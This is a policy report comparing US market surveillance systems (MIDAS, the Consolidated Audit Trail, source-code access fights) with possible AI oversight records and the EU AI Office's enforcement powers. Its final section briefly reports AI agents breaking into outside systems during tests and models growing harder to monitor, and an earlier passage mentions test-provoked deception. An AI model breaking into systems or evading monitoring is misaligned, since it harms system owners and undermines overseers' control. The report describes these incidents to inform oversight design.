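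The methods that embody the regulator's judgment are also worth owning. NEAT's tests came from examiners who knew how advisers cheat, and the SEC could change them without negotiating with a vendor. The equivalent for AI evaluators is the tasks and scoring rules. AISI loses little by sharing Inspect, but if the tasks become public, developers may train on them, even by accident, and the scores will no longer measure ability. Evaluators also need to keep the logs, because staff may discover a fault months later and have to work out which results it affected.

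MIDAS has lasted more than 13 years because "order", "trade" and "cancellation" still mean what they did in 2013. The main change has been volume. SEC staff calculated that the median number of daily options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, nearly 28 times as many. More servers can handle much of that growth without a new kind of tool.

AI tests become outdated faster. The first success on AISI's hardest network came eight months after the first on its small one. Once every leading model passes a test, the test cannot show which is more capable or how quickly they are improving. The models also change quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.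 For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If an evaluator takes six months to build a harder test, the ability it is meant to detect may therefore be freely available before the test is finished.

Inspect can probably stay in use for years because its basic structure of task, model and score is flexible. The networks and tasks that run on it need continual replacement. AISI can repeat an attack for less than $200, but it will have to keep paying specialists who understand both current models and current defences to design networks that the next models cannot already beat.

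## The shared record of every US stock and options order

MIDAS can show SEC staff that someone placed and cancelled a large order, but not who it was or which brokers handled it. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is meant to fill that gap for US stocks and options. Exchanges and brokers report each step of an order, and software links the steps. The SEC proposed the database on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the Flash Crash. The exchanges declared it complete in July 2024, and in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over from them.

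### The earlier records

The records that SEC staff struggled to merge in 2010 had developed separately. For decades the SEC sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, asking who had traded a particular stock. The forms became electronic in the late 1980s, but people still call them blue sheets. Enforcement settlements later led to two sets of order records, according to the SEC's April 2026 concept release, which asks for comments before the agency proposes a rule. A 1996 settlement required FINRA's predecessor to build a timed record of orders in Nasdaq shares, and a 2000 settlement required a group of options exchanges to do the same for options.

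By 2011 FINRA's audit trail covered all exchange-listed shares, and FINRA was adding data from the exchanges that had hired it to police their markets. The combined data was the closest thing to a shared record, but merging the sources was still slow and prone to error. SEC staff also had to request the data each time they wanted it.

### One order for 1,000 shares

Suppose a customer tells Broker A to buy 1,000 shares for no more than $30 each. The broker splits the order between two exchanges, one exchange fills part of the order, and five minutes later the customer cancels the rest. The CAT would receive reports roughly like these, though the codes here are invented.

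| Time | Reported by | Event | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives order for 1,000 shares | A17 |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A | Sends 600 to Exchange X | A17-1, from A17 |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A | Sends 400 to Exchange Y | A17-2, from A17 |
| 10:00:00.021 | Exchange X | Receives 600 | A17-1, now X903 |
| 10:00:00.022 | Exchange Y | Receives 400 | A17-2, now Y448 |
| 10:00:04.310 | Exchange X | Trades 250 | X903 |
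| 10:05:00.003 | Exchange X | Cancels 350 | X903 |
| 10:05:00.004 | Exchange Y | Cancels 400 | Y448 |

The customer has bought 250 shares and cancelled 750. Without the codes, an analyst could count the same shares several times, as in 2010.

The software avoids this by matching codes. A17-1 appears in both the broker's report of sending the order and Exchange X's report of receiving it, so the two reports must describe the same 600 shares. X903 then links the order to the trade and the cancellation. The exchanges' plan for the CAT calls this a "daisy chain". FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, gives the completed chain its own code.

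Broker A also reports a code for the customer's account. Each broker uses its own account codes, so the CAT uses another code to link one customer's accounts at different brokers. The broker's software turns the customer's social security number into a scrambled value, and a separate part of the CAT scrambles that value again to produce the customer code. The CAT never holds the social security number, but the same number always produces the same code.

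The customer code helps regulators detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel. For example, a trader could buy shares through Broker A while posting large sell orders through Broker B to push the price down. MIDAS would show the orders but not that they came from the same trader. The blue sheets would identify the buyer but omit the sell orders, because they never traded. In the CAT, both sets of orders have the same customer code.

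### Clocks and deadlines

The times in the reports must also be comparable. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks that record only manual orders could be off by up to a second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the logs for three years.

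Fifty milliseconds is a long time in high-frequency trading. If Broker A's clock ran 40 milliseconds fast, the exchange would appear to have received the order before the broker sent it. An analyst can use the codes to correct that sequence, because an order must be sent before it is received. The codes don't help with unrelated orders from two brokers. One broker's clock could be 50 milliseconds fast and the other's 50 milliseconds slow, so an analyst could not tell from the brokers' times alone which order came first if they were less than 100 milliseconds apart.

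Firms must report each day's events by 8 a.m. on the following day. FINRA CAT returns a list of errors by noon, and the firms have until 8 a.m. on the third day to correct them. Regulators can see the raw data on the second day and the corrected, linked version on the sixth. This is much faster than the months the SEC needed in 2010. But the CAT covers only stocks and options, so it would still not contain the E-mini futures orders that the crash began with.

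### How the links fail

A chain breaks if the records at its two ends don't match. If Broker A reports the code A17-1 but sends Exchange X the code A171, the software shows one order that left the broker and apparently never arrived, and another that arrived with no record of being sent. The broker can usually correct this before the deadline. Late reports cause more trouble, because FINRA CAT may have to process the chain again.

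Some links between orders are missing from the CAT because the broker never had them. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one large order before sending it to the market. If one program stores the customers' orders and another does the trading, the broker may have no automatic link between those orders and the large one. The SEC has excused brokers in that position from reporting the link until January 2028. An investigator may therefore be able to follow the large order but not tell, from the CAT alone, which customers' orders went into it.

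The customer codes can also fail, because a foreign customer who shows a passport to one broker and a different identity document to another may end up with two codes. Someone could do this deliberately to hide a pattern of trading.

Brokers and the SEC have argued for years about whether brokers must report instructions that do not appear in an order message. A broker can set up its connection to an exchange so that the same instruction, such as "do not send this on to another exchange", applies to every order sent through it. The original rules required both the broker and the exchange to report the setting. Brokers objected that it was not in their own records. The SEC exempted them from reporting six such settings in 2023 and extended the exemption to all settings in January 2026. The receiving firm must still report them, so the record should still include them, but there is no second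 report to reveal a mistake by the receiver.

Spoken offers on exchange trading floors are even harder to report. The exchanges wanted to leave them out permanently, and the industry's cost estimates assumed every firm on the floor would hire a full-time employee just to report them. The SEC thought firms could find a cheaper way and gave them until July 2030.

### Why it took until 2024

In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the self-regulatory organizations to write a joint plan for the CAT, choose a builder and run the system together. It took them more than four years, until November 2016, to get a plan approved. In January 2017 they chose Thesys, a technology affiliate of Tradeworx, which had supplied MIDAS. Exchanges were due to start reporting in November 2017 but started a year late. In early 2019 the exchanges dropped Thesys and gave the work to FINRA.

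That August the exchanges and FINRA moved the project into a new company that they owned in equal shares, according to an SEC (2023) notice. Brokers then joined in five phases, and FINRA switched off its own order trail in September 2021. On 15 July 2024, almost eight years after the SEC had approved the plan, the owners told it that the CAT was fully implemented. In 2016 the SEC had expected brokers to report to old and new systems at once for no more than two and a half years.

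The new company's owners compete with one another for trading, and each has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT. A corporate group with several exchanges therefore has several votes. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Since the most important decisions need a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes, those four groups could pass anything they agreed on, even if FINRA and the independent exchanges objected. FINRA is both an owner with one vote and the parent of the company's main contractor.

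Brokers have no vote on the operating committee. They sit on a separate advisory committee, whose advice the exchanges can ignore. The SEC cannot easily change this, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the law does not allow outsiders to vote on an operating committee of this kind. People who understood brokers' systems therefore had to argue about the specification without a vote. The exchanges had little commercial reason to hurry a system whose main user would be their regulator.

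The exchanges and brokers also disagreed about who should bear the risk of a data breach. Before brokers could report, the exchanges wanted them to sign an agreement that capped the exchanges' liability to each broker at $500 a year. Brokers refused to accept that risk for a database they did not control. The exchanges dropped the cap in 2020 so that reporting could begin. They then asked the SEC to approve a similar cap, which it rejected in 2021.

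The specification also kept changing. The SEC and the industry were still arguing about what the 2016 plan required long after reporting had started, and a change to a required field can require new software at every firm that reports it. It is hard to say how many months of delay each of these problems caused. The clearest case is the failed first contract, which left the exchanges looking for a new builder more than two years after the SEC had approved their plan.

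### Costs against the 2016 estimate

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first CAT budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, two thirds of the CFTC's budget. Trading also produced far more data than expected. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days, but the CAT processed 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024.

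| Basis | Annual cost | Annual volume | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 expectation | $55.8 million | 14.6 trillion records | $3.82 |
| First 2025 budget, 2024 volume | $248 million | 154 trillion events | $1.61 |
| Initial 2026 budget, 2024 volume | $156 million | 154 trillion events | $1.01 |

The total cost rose more than fourfold while the volume rose more than tenfold, so the cost per event fell by over half. At the cost per event expected in 2016, the 2024 volume would have cost about $588 million.

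These figures are only roughly comparable. A "record" in the 2016 plan may not be the same as an "event" in the later counts, and the table compares budgets for 2025 and 2026 with the volume for 2024. It also leaves out what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their own reports. The lower unit cost doesn't show that the exchanges managed the project well, since storage and computing became much cheaper over the same years.

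The savings since 2024 suggest that some of the money bought little of value. The 2025 budget fell to $228 million in May and $188 million in November. The exchanges then approved about $156 million for 2026, and by March that budget was around $147 million, according to *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* by SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokers.

The savings came mostly from doing less work on the data. In December 2024 the SEC relaxed the requirements for handling options market makers' quotes. In September 2025 it relaxed the deadlines for linking events and the rules on reprocessing late reports. In March 2026 it let the exchanges delete options market makers' quotes after six months and all other data after three years. It also imposed a spending cap. In a press release (SEC, 2026), SEC chair Atkins called the March changes a step in the right direction,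 with "still many more steps to be taken".

The three-year limit is a more serious loss than the options quotes from two years ago, which few investigators need in full. A slow pattern of insider trading, the kind ARTEMIS searches for, could now continue for longer than the CAT keeps the orders. Brokers must keep some records for six years, but the SEC would have to ask each broker for them.

### The fight over who pays

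The SEC approved a way of dividing the cost in September 2023. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, and Citadel Securities, a large market maker, challenged it in court. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the SEC's order. The judges said the SEC had not adequately justified letting the exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers, and had relied on old cost estimates from 2016.

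After the ruling, the exchanges kept the CAT running with reserves they had already collected. Citadel Securities (2025) argued that the exchanges' next funding proposal also exceeded the SEC's authority. In January 2026 the firm asked the SEC to write new rules on the reserves. The SEC agreed that the firm had raised important questions but declined to act immediately.

The SEC approved the new division of costs on 16 March 2026 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). For every trade, the exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the charge, the buyer's broker a third and the seller's broker a third. If the year's costs were $156 million, brokers would pay $104 million directly. The exchanges may not create a special fee to pass on the other $52 million, but they can try to recover it by raising their ordinary fees, which the SEC reviews. SIFMA's complaint that its members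 and their customers bear most of the cost is therefore fair.

The March order is temporary, and the exchanges cannot bill brokers under it after 31 March 2028. The American Securities Association challenged it in the same appeals court eight days after the SEC approved it. Meanwhile, the bills have continued. One options exchange, MIAX, told the SEC (2026) that it would charge its members CAT fees from May to December, and FINRA (2026) filed to bill brokers for some costs from before 2022.

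### Privacy and security

The original plan would have put names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same system as a record of every stock and options order each investor placed. Critics feared that a hacker might steal the data, or that the government might use it to watch people it had no reason to suspect. These two dangers need different remedies.

The head of the American Securities Association called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The fear of hacking was reasonable given the SEC's record. Hackers broke into its company-filing system in 2016 and traded on unpublished announcements, and a more recent lapse with sensitive data at the SEC led to new calls to remove investors' identities from the CAT.

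The SEC removed the personal data in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement for names, addresses and birth years of people in the United States. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held.

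Today, an investigator who finds suspicious orders sees a customer code. The CAT shows which account codes belong to that customer at each broker, and the investigator then asks those brokers for the name. This takes longer, but it prevents anyone from browsing a central list of investors and their trades. Regulators still have to send these requests manually, because the electronic blue sheets do not use the CAT's codes. SIFMA and another industry group have proposed a new request system built around the account codes, and FINRA was considering one in March 2026.

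Until such a system exists, brokers have to report trades to the CAT and also answer blue-sheet requests about many of the same trades. The SEC had promised to consider retiring the blue sheets once the CAT was reliable. Removing the names from the CAT made that harder, because the blue sheets still supply them. The industry had asked for better privacy, but this change has delayed the reduction in duplicate reporting that it also asked for.

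Removing the names left some security risks. SIFMA says it understands that regulators can download large sets of CAT data into their own systems, which gives hackers more places to attack. It wants analysts to work inside a single secure environment instead. Large trading firms are also at risk because a thief could use their order histories to work out their strategies.

Civil-liberties critics do not think that replacing names with codes is enough. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, argues that the CAT exceeds the SEC's legal powers and threatens Americans' rights. Investors have also brought a class action in Texas that challenges the SEC's authority to order the database. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reported trade groups' warnings of "Orwellian" threats to investors' privacy. A person's investments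 can reveal their income, their plans and occasionally their politics, and most people in the CAT have done nothing to attract suspicion. The codes reduce this problem but do not resolve the objection of principle, because the government can still reconnect them to names whenever it has a regulatory purpose.

### What regulators use it for

Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC "not to dismantle the CAT any more than it already has". It cited the Flash Crash as the reason for having a consolidated audit trail. FINRA (2026) similarly argued that a consolidated trail supports market integrity and that any new design should draw on the lessons of the past 16 years.

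There is good evidence that regulators depend on the CAT. FINRA replaced its own order trail with the CAT, so much of the daily policing of US brokers now relies on CAT data. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2025 that its exchanges needed the customer codes to meet their legal duties. The CAT is also the only source where SEC staff can see the orders behind suspected spoofing across several markets.

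The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has also helped the SEC bring cases. In December 2022 the SEC charged a trader at a large asset manager with tipping off an associate about the firm's upcoming orders, in a scheme that allegedly made $47 million. The SEC said its staff used the CAT to uncover the trading. The database suited the case well because staff had to compare the exact times of one customer's trades with those of another's orders.

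The CAT has not made the SEC's public explanations quick. SEC staff used CAT data to study the wild trading in GameStop shares in January 2021, but their report came out nearly nine months later. The Flash Crash report took less time, though the two events were different and the CAT was unfinished in 2021.

It is harder to judge whether all this justifies spending about $150 million a year. In April 2026, the SEC itself asked the public whether the CAT was necessary and which features it could drop. It would help to know how many investigations would have failed without the CAT and how much staff time it saves. Closing the CAT looks unwise because FINRA relies on it, but some of the data fields it collects may be unnecessary.

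### The November 2026 proposal

In August 2026 Atkins said the SEC would restructure the CAT, rescind the 2012 rule and look at whether it had the resources to take over (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The formal proposal followed on 20 November. Under it, the SEC would own the database, and exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or to a contractor. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's annual budget. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

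The plan has unusually broad support. SIFMA welcomed it, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), as did the American Securities Association. Legis1 reported that FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had already backed funding through Congress when the SEC asked for views in April. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also favoured the plan and blamed the current funding model for cost overruns and legal uncertainty. Healthy Markets, an investor group, had petitioned for something similar in 2024.

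Their main argument is that the SEC would have a reason to drop features it does not need if it had to ask Congress to fund the CAT. Until now, the SEC has decided what the CAT must do, the exchanges have decided how to do it, and brokers have paid most of the bill. Investors would still pay in the end under the new arrangement, because the SEC recovers its budget through the fee on share sales.

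Randall reported that the restructuring would cut annual running costs by more than $100 million. That is almost exactly the difference between the first 2025 budget and the $147 million budget of March 2026, so these may be savings the exchanges have already made. Another cut of that size would bring the CAT's annual cost below what the SEC estimated in 2016, while the system handles ten times the data.

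The proposal has risks. The CAT would cost $147 million, nearly 8% of the $1.9 billion the SEC requested for 2027, and the SEC would take it on after planning to cut its technology staff by almost a quarter. Congress could cut the CAT's funding in any year, and the SEC no longer has a reserve fund to cover a shortfall. The exchanges also use the CAT to police their own members, and Nasdaq and Cboe want equal access to the data. The SEC would have to decide whether to give it free to for-profit companies it regulates. SIFMA suggests that FINRA CAT could keep running the system, which would at least avoid changing the builder again.

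### A comparable record for AI

No database links what advanced AI systems do across companies. Such a record could contain four kinds of information, which are at very different stages of development.

| Record | Useful fields | What lacks a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Model version, time, harm, safeguards in use, how staff found the problem | What counts as an incident or a near miss |
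| Evaluation results | Model version, tasks, tools, limits on time and cost, number of attempts, score | How to describe test conditions so that scores are comparable |
| Agent activity logs | Instructions, actions, systems used, approvals by people | Almost everything, including what counts as one action |
| Computing use | Chips, hours, number of calculations, purpose | Which experiments and later training to include |

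Computing use is probably the easiest to standardize, because engineers already count calculations and chip-hours. For incidents, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025, but definitions are still difficult. New York's RAISE Act, for example, leaves out deception that a test was designed to provoke. A common form needs a field for whether a test was designed to provoke the behavior, or officials will compare real incidents with staged ones.

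AI evaluation records need the same care. AISI's Inspect software already produces a structured log of each test, which would be a sensible starting point. The record has to keep the test conditions with the score, because AISI's Zero Energy result would mislead anyone who saw only the success rate.

Agent logs are the closest match to the CAT, and the most difficult. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a supplier and place an order. The agent might use another company's model to compare prices, run a program on a third company's computers and send an e-mail through a fourth. If the e-mail turns out to be fraudulent, each company will hold only part of the record, kept with its own codes and clocks. An investigator would have to piece these records together, as SEC staff had to in 2010.

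The most useful part of the CAT to copy here is the chain of codes. The first company would give the task a code, and every company that received part of the work would have to keep that code alongside its own. This costs little if engineers plan for it from the start, but far more once thousands of firms have built systems that throw the code away. The companies would also need reasonably accurate clocks and a deadline for correcting broken links.

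A central database of all agent activity would be a mistake. A stock order contains little more than a price, a quantity and a few instructions, yet collecting orders centrally started a long fight over privacy. Agent logs can contain medical questions, trade secrets and private letters. It would be better for companies to keep the logs themselves, in a common format and for a fixed period, and hand over a particular chain when an authority has a reason to ask. It took years of dispute for the CAT to adopt this arrangement for customers' names.

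The drawback is that an authority cannot look for patterns nobody has reported. It could partly make up for this by asking every developer to run the same search and report the counts, but it would depend on them to do so honestly. Incident reports, evaluation results and computing totals are much smaller and usually contain little information about individual users, so an authority could safely hold them centrally if it protected details of security flaws and commercial secrets.

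AI oversight bodies should not copy the CAT's governance. Supervised companies should advise on the format, because they know what their systems can record, but competing companies should not control the project by vote. Whoever decides what to collect should have to justify the cost. The authority should also accept only one format, because the CAT accepts several and FINRA CAT has to spend computing power converting them.

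An AI authority would also benefit from starting with a few data fields and adding others when an investigation shows they are needed. The SEC began with a very long list and has spent years granting exemptions from it. The authority could test a short incident form and a task code with a handful of developers, then check whether its staff can trace one invented task from beginning to end.

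## Legal powers to obtain records, source code and model access

The Consolidated Audit Trail automatically gives regulators every US stock and options order. It does not contain the software that sent the orders, the limits the firm set on that software, or the e-mails in which staff discussed the results. To get those, a regulator needs legal power over the firm. Roughly from weakest to strongest, such powers let it require routine reports, request records, examine the firm on site, issue a subpoena (a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce), and access the algorithm itself.

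US market regulators have obtained firms' records for decades but have fought with industry over access to source code. The EU has claimed the power to demand access to AI models, including their source code, while AISI and CAISI depend on developers' consent.

### Reports, examinations and subpoenas in US law

Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC examine brokers and exchanges and decide which records they must make, how long they must keep them and what they must routinely report. A broker, for example, must record the terms and time of each customer order and keep that record for three years. The SEC can request the record without suspecting the broker of wrongdoing.

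One broker's records are of limited use if a trader spreads its business across several. To address this, the SEC proposed the large trader rule three weeks before the Flash Crash and adopted it in July 2011. Anyone who controls trades of at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register. The SEC issues the trader an identification number, which the trader gives to all its brokers and they attach to their records. Suppose a firm buys 900,000 shares through each of three brokers in one day. No single broker handles 2 million shares, but the firm must register because its total is 2.7 million. The SEC can then ask all three brokers for the trades under that number, and they must have the data ready the next morning.

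Examiners can go deeper because Section 17 lets them inspect a broker's records at any time, again without suspicion, as long as the examination is "reasonable". Staff usually request a list of documents, question employees, visit the office and finish with a letter about what the firm needs to fix. They refer anything serious to the enforcement division. Erozan Kurtas's quantitative analysts joined visits like these, so a firm's programmers had to explain their systems to people who could understand them.

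A subpoena can also reach people the SEC does not regulate, such as a software supplier or a trader's former colleague. The SEC first has to issue a formal order of investigation naming the staff who may send subpoenas. From 2009 the head of enforcement could approve that order, but in March 2025 the commissioners took back that power. If the recipient refuses, the SEC must ask a federal judge to enforce the subpoena, and the recipient can argue that the demand is too broad.

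The term "source code" does not appear in any of these provisions. Reuters reported in September 2011 that the SEC and FINRA had asked high-frequency trading firms for details of their strategies and, in some cases, for their code. A 2017 House bill, the Protection of Source Code Act, would have required the SEC to issue a subpoena before obtaining source code, but it did not become law.

### MiFID II and the duty to explain an algorithm

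The EU's main law on securities trading, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018 and puts more of the work on the firm. Under Article 17, a firm that uses algorithmic trading must tell its national regulator and the venues where it trades that it does so. The regulator can then demand, once or on a regular schedule, a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its software, its main risk controls and details of its tests.

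Detailed rules require a firm to test a new algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits on, for example, the number of securities and the size of orders. Every year the firm must review its algorithmic trading and stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. It must have a "kill" function that can cancel all its waiting orders, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. For each material change to the software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Order records also carry a code for the algorithm responsible, so an investigator can trace a suspicious order to the documents on that algorithm.

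Several of these duties would have helped at Knight Capital. A proper release procedure might have caught the server that lacked the new code, and a working kill function could have ended the losses well before 45 minutes had passed.

The weakness of MiFID II is that it relies on firms to describe their own trading software. A regulator without programmers can confirm that a firm has written a description, but is unlikely to notice if the software does something else. National regulators also have a general right to any data relevant to their duties, which could include code, but everyday supervision depends on the firm's account. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, so the FCA is in much the same position.

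### Regulation AT

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have given it access to firms' source code. Most of the proposal dealt with risk controls, testing and the registration of traders who connected directly to futures exchanges. One provision would have required firms to keep a repository of their source code, with every version used in live trading and a history of changes. That would have made the code a required record. Under an existing CFTC rule, any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could inspect required records, so both agencies could have seen the code without a subpoena.

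Trading firms saw this as a threat to their most valuable property. A strategy that exploits a small price pattern stops making money once competitors copy it, and CFTC staff could leave to work for those competitors. Firms already guarded such code closely. In 2009 the FBI arrested Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer, for copying some of the bank's trading code as he left for a new job.

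The firms also doubted that the government could keep code safe. Earlier in 2015, the federal personnel office had disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. Besides copying trading code, a thief might learn from it what makes an algorithm buy or sell, and then create those conditions on purpose. This objection was strongest for code that CFTC staff took back to their own computers. But the proposal left the repository with the firm, where staff could have read sensitive parts on a machine with no internet connection, as experts often do in patent lawsuits.

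J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected mainly to the loss of legal process. A firm can challenge a subpoena before handing anything over, but it has much less room to challenge an inspection. He also worried that other agencies and foreign governments would demand the same access. A more practical problem was that some firms bought their trading software from suppliers and had never held the source code.

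Supporters of access, including the CFTC's chair, Timothy Massad, replied that the agency already handled highly confidential records. After a disruption, its staff would need the exact version of the program that had been running. Trading firms change their software constantly, and a subpoena can't recover last month's version if nobody saved it. With the code, investigators could also check whether a firm's explanation of its algorithm was true.

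The CFTC considerably narrowed its proposal in November 2016. The revised version would have let staff obtain source code only with a subpoena or through a "special call", a demand that the commissioners would have to approve. It also covered only traders averaging at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, which cut the estimated number of firms from about 420 to about 120. Giancarlo still dissented, because a special call would not have given firms the same chance as a subpoena to go to court before handing over code.

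Giancarlo took over as head of the CFTC two months later, and the proposal stalled. The agency withdrew it in June 2020 under his successor, Heath Tarbert, and adopted three broad principles that December. These require exchanges to have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles bind the exchanges, so trading firms have no new duty to keep code or show it to anyone.

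Giancarlo had a good argument against inspection on demand, but it was much weaker against making firms keep old versions of their trading code, which discloses nothing until an investigator has a reason to ask. The CFTC dropped both ideas. It can still subpoena trading code, but the version it needs may no longer exist.

### What source code reveals about a live market

Reading source code would have only partly explained the Flash Crash. A competent reader could have worked out from the mutual fund's 9% rule that the algorithm would try to sell about 900 contracts after a minute in which others traded 10,000, and about 3,600 after a minute in which they traded 40,000. But the program would not have shown that high-frequency firms were about to create the extra volume. An investigator needs the order records of many firms to see that.

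Source code review can also miss errors in how software is installed. Knight Capital would have lost its money even if its new code had been perfect, because one of its eight servers was running different code. A list of the software installed on each server would have exposed the problem faster than a line-by-line review.

The risk a trading program poses depends on its settings as well as its code. The same program can be low-risk with a maximum order of 100 shares and dangerous with a maximum of 100,000, and firms often keep such settings in a separate file that traders can change during the day. An investigator therefore needs the code, the settings, the market data the program received and a log of what it did. With these, they can rerun the program and check whether it makes the same decisions, but they cannot see how other traders would have reacted if it had acted differently.

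Code is good evidence of purpose. If a program is written to place large orders and cancel them whenever they are about to be filled, its owner will struggle to argue that the cancellations were accidental.

These limits are more serious with AI. The code that runs a large language model may be short and ordinary. The model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. Legal access to its source code is therefore much less useful than the right to test the model under suitable conditions.

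### Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act

The AI Act provides for both. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Developers of the most advanced models already have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission describes informal compliance talks as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

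Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires a developer to prepare, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, can ask it to send a request. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second, more forceful request and then fine the company for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

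The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the EU AI Office evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The AI Office can get deeper access than an SEC examiner, but in fewer circumstances, because an examiner needs no such grounds to visit a broker.

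In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified how deep this access can go. It can include the model's weights, the computers that host it and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can also cover every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test tasks secret from the developer.

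The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It has to consider whether they had contracts with the developer, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This protection is sensible, but it will rule out or complicate the appointment of some of the best candidates, because many people who know how to test advanced models have recently done so for the companies that make them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the pool of qualified independent evaluators was already small.

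When the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behavior. If the evidence points to a breach and the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure without waiting for a full investigation.

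The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The same cap applies to companies that break the Act's rules, refuse information or access, give misleading answers, or ignore a required measure, so a company can be fined as much for refusing evaluators access as for the offence they might have found.

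Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Each new step in the investigation restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

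### The first requests, from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv also reported, two days later, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The requests were titled "Simple request for information".

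There were two sets of questions. One set, for developers of advanced models, covered how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data. Euractiv gave the figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright questions alone, while later reports gave it for the requests as a whole. Most of the companies probably received only the copyright questions.

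It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. Over the summer, AI agents from both companies had broken into outside systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had still not said whether either company had received a formal request, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The August requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office, while OpenAI and Anthropic were already in such talks.

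By 12 October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese firms had received binding requests (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October. Most likely, the first general requests went out on 24 August and the ones about the break-ins followed in September or early October.

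In November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December it was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

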